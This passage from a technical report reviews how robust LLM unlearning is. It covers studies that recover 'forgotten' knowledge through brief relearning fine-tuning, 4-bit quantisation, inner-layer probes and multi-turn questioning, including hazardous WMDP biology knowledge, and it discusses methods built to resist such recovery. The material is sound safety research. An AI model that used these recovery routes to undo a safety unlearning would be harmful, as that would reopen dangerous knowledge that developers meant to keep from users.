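Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate whether knowledge is still in a real language model after unlearning, so researchers try to bring the knowledge back or look for traces of it inside the model.

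| Test | If the knowledge turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brief relearning: fine-tune the model for a short time | It was probably still in the weights, as long as a model that never had it doesn't learn it equally fast | Other fine-tuning might still recover it |
| Reduced precision: round the weights | It was still in the weights, because rounding teaches the model nothing | The weights may have moved too far for rounding to undo the change |
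| Inner-layer probes: read answers from the activations | It reaches that layer, even if the model doesn't output it | The weights may hold it in a form the probe misses |
| Multi-turn questioning: ask again within a conversation | Someone without access to the weights can reach it | The weights may still hold it |

### The independent-facts test

Relearning is hard to interpret when the fine-tuning data contains the forgotten facts, because the model may be learning them from that data rather than recovering knowledge it kept. Counting the fine-tuning steps helps only if we know how many a model that never learned the facts would need. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on forgotten facts that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain.

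1. They collect facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of 20th-century events, and split them into five groups of 157.
2. They make the model forget all five groups.
3. They fine-tune it on four of the groups.
4. They test it on the fifth.

The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so fine-tuning on four groups in step 3 can't teach the model the facts in the fifth. But if unlearning only gave the model a general tendency not to answer such questions, this fine-tuning should reverse that tendency for the fifth group too. If unlearning had removed the facts, fine-tuning wouldn't bring back those in the fifth group.

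Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Besides the event years, they used exam questions grouped by subject and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's, after the same fine-tuning of both. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

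The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovered to 70.4%, the rate would be 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower it to about 83%.

As a check, they also invented people with random birthdays and ran the fine-tuning on a model that had never learned those birthdays. Its accuracy was at most 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the fine-tuning had taught it almost nothing about the fifth group.

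When a model had instead learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%, close to chance. This is more evidence that fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU's, are easier to unlearn than pretrained ones.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some facts would not bring back the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which nobody can split into independent pieces.

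### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a model, rounding its weights to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantisation alone can reverse unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that also try to preserve their other abilities retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

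These are their recitation scores for the Harry Potter books in MUSE.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

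Rounding gives a model no new text to learn from, so the passages must still have been in the weights. The model retrained from scratch without the books reproduced no more of them after rounding.

The explanation is simple arithmetic. With N bits, quantisation replaces a weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

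Suppose the largest weight is 200, so quantization rounds weights to multiples of 25 at 4 bits and of about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values become 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they become 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change remains.

Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because developers use low learning rates to protect its other abilities. Most weights therefore round to the same 4-bit values as the original model's. The same effect appears on the retain set, where NPO with a KL penalty had lowered the score to 35.1. Rounding raised it to 50.4, almost the same as the rounded original's 50.5.

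The obvious remedy is to change the model more during unlearning. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, does this with a higher learning rate, but updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. With NPO and a KL penalty, SURE cut the 4-bit model's recitation score from 70.9 to 16.1, but also lowered its retain-set score from 50.4 to 34.9. With gradient ascent and training on the retain set, SURE prevented recitation but reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2.

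Later methods aim to get past the rounding threshold more efficiently. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the change in LoRA adapters. *QUAIL* (2026) adds a loss that requires a minimum gap between the model's logits before and after unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, rounding to 4 bits raised recitation of the MUSE news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8 and didn't raise recitation of the books. Knowledge of the news rose more, from 19.4 to 28.8. Rounding is probably the easiest of these tests to pass, since a method only has to move the weights far enough.

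### Looking inside hundreds of models

The largest audit covers 398 public models that eight methods had made forget 20 of TOFU's authors. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, asked each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name. Where the model didn't output the name, they estimated which words its middle layers were leading towards and checked whether part of the name was in the top ten. They then placed each model on a scale between the retain model and the original:

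$$\text{score}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retain}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retain}}}$$

A is the share of questions for which part of the name appeared. If A were 60% for the original model, 10% for the retain model and 45% for the unlearned model, the score would be 0.7.

| Method | Models above the retain model | Significantly above | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
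| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| Gradient difference | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| All eight methods | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

Refusal training left the names as easy to find as before. NPO did best, at 46%, which is about what chance would produce if the models did not differ from the retain model.

When Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, a higher score also predicted more and faster recovery, but it couldn't predict which facts would return. Training models directly to lower the score did lower it, but those models then recovered more. They had learned to pass the audit without losing the knowledge, so the audit is useful only for models that haven't been trained to pass it.

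Other audits also found traces of the knowledge, but their results differ on which methods leave the fewest. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured how much a Llama model's activations still revealed about which data it had been trained on. It found 0.41 bits after gradient-based methods, 0.08 after RMU and almost none in a retrained model. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on three benchmarks and also found remaining knowledge, though some of its question sets were very small.

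RMU therefore looks poor in one audit and excellent in another. Relearning results support the poor rating. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) briefly fine-tuned unlearned 1-billion-parameter Llama models on TOFU and measured extraction strength, which should be low for forgotten authors.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on retained authors | After fine-tuning on retained and forgotten authors |
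|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The retain model, which was trained without the forgotten data, hardly improved even when the fine-tuning data included the forgotten answers, so the fine-tuning was too short to teach them. The improvement in the unlearned models must therefore be mostly recovered knowledge. The model unlearned with RMU recovered the most, probably because RMU scrambles the activations in a few layers and leaves much of the knowledge in the weights. Auditors who examine only activations can easily miss this remaining knowledge.

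*SoK* describes another trace of the forgotten knowledge, which is visible without recovering any of it. After gradient ascent on TOFU, a model's internal representations of retained authors were still close to those of authors it had never seen, but its representations of forgotten authors had moved far from both. A model that had really forgotten those authors should treat them like ones it had never seen. The unlearned model still distinguished them from unseen authors, and apparently used the difference as a signal to answer badly.

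### Asking a second time

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) gave unlearned models a second try at WMDP's biology questions. In one test they just asked the model to reconsider its answer. In another they told it when its first answer was wrong and ruled that option out. A model that only guesses would get 25% right on the first try in that test and a third of the rest on the second, for a total of 50%.

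| Llama 3 8B | First answer | Wrong option ruled out | Asked to reconsider | General exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 83.1% | 65.5% | 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 75.7% | 41.5% | 24.8% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 70.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 53.8% | 26.8% | 55.2% |

Scores of 70% or more are far above chance, so gradient ascent and NPO had left much of the knowledge in place. But these models also did little better than chance on general exam questions, and no company would offer such a model to the public. Their first scores may have been low mainly because they could no longer handle multiple choice.

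Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. After a series of sociology questions, the score of NPO with a KL penalty rose from 25.8% to 33.4% on biology and from 28.4% to 36.9% on the general exam. The similar gains suggest that the conversation partly restored the ability to answer exam questions in general, rather than knowledge of biology in particular.

RMU was steadier, but partly because the model had become rigid. When told that an answer was wrong, it chose a different one only 18% of the time, while the original model almost always did.

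### Why relearning is easy

Models can recover forgotten material after fine-tuning on harmless text that doesn't contain it. In earlier tests with the BLUR benchmark, this seemed to work best when the text was on the same topic as the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more updates than others. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. When the forgotten material was Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books.

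They argue that sentence form matters more than topic. In one experiment, a model had to forget the full names of ten TOFU authors, including Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the names, even though its questions contained them. Training on the second set restored names after a few updates. Gradient ascent seems to have taught the model not to complete sentences of the form "The author's full name is", and training on other names reversed that. Yoon and colleagues therefore paraphrased the forget set in many forms before unlearning, which made the forgotten information harder to recover and did less damage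 to the model's utility.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a geometric explanation. A model's internal representations vary a great deal in a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly in the many others. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones, which many texts share, so fine-tuning on similar text easily changes them back. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse in direction k is

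$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. If cT is 1, a direction with a variance of 4 recovers 98% of the change, and one with a variance of 0.04 recovers only 4%. In their measurements, dominant components often recovered more than 90%.

The two explanations are compatible, since sentence form is the kind of thing that many texts share.

### Methods built to resist relearning

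Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, removes the dominant components from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the change into the minor components. They combined MCU with CIR, an earlier method that filters the gradients in a similar way, and evaluated the combination with Deeb and Roger's test. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts before and after fine-tuning on the other facts. "MLP Breaking" trains the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original direction.

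| Method | Event years | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 → 64.3 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 30.8 → 54.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7 → 37.4 | 27.9 → 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 33.7 | 32.2 → 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7 → 39.4 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 30.9 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

MCU alone made little difference in biology, and CIR accounts for much of the improvement elsewhere. Combined with MLP Breaking, MCU and CIR kept accuracy near chance after the fine-tuning and lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. This is the strongest result of its kind in this report, but Xiao and colleagues did not test whether it survives quantisation. Caution is also warranted because an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning failed Deeb and Roger's test once they tried a wider range of settings.

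Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' method, FRP, relies on the fact that fine-tuning hardly changes weights that its data doesn't activate. It sets weights to zero if they respond much more to forgotten text than to retained text. On TOFU, extraction strength after fine-tuning on retained and forgotten authors was 0.104, compared with 0.331 for NPO. But utility before fine-tuning was 0.384, well below the retain model's 0.596. A gentler version had a utility of 0.494 and an extraction strength of 0.201.

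Other gains are smaller. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower relearning than with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training, but faster than in a retrained model. *BLADE* (2026) almost eliminated leaks on TOFU's smallest forget set, but it also reports that both its method and a close rival do worse after fine-tuning on the forgotten material.

Low recovery can also indicate damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned 11 models after unlearning on WMDP. RMU regained about 27 percentage points, while some models regained little because they no longer worked properly on any task. A claim that a model resists relearning therefore needs to be reported with a utility score.

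### When is suppression enough?

Most current methods seem to suppress knowledge more than they remove it. *SoK* argues that this may not matter in a commercial product, as long as the model doesn't reproduce the material under expected conditions of use. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly says that behavioural suppression holds against outsiders who can only send ordinary prompts. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but warn that developers tend to overestimate how hard they have made it.

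Suppressing hazardous knowledge without removing it is reasonable if the model stays on a company's servers. The aim is to keep dangerous answers from users, and the company can also add filters, monitor requests and limit access. Suppression is also reasonable for insults and stereotypes in a company's own chatbot, where the target is the output itself. In both cases, keeping the weights private is not enough. Quantising the model, updating it or letting customers fine-tune it may accidentally undo the forgetting, so the company should test the version that people use.

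Suppression is not enough for hazardous knowledge in an open model, because anyone can fine-tune the weights to recover it. Suppression also does not satisfy a request to erase personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR, however well the company guards the model. Whether it is enough for copyrighted books depends on whether the weights can legally be a copy, which is unsettled.
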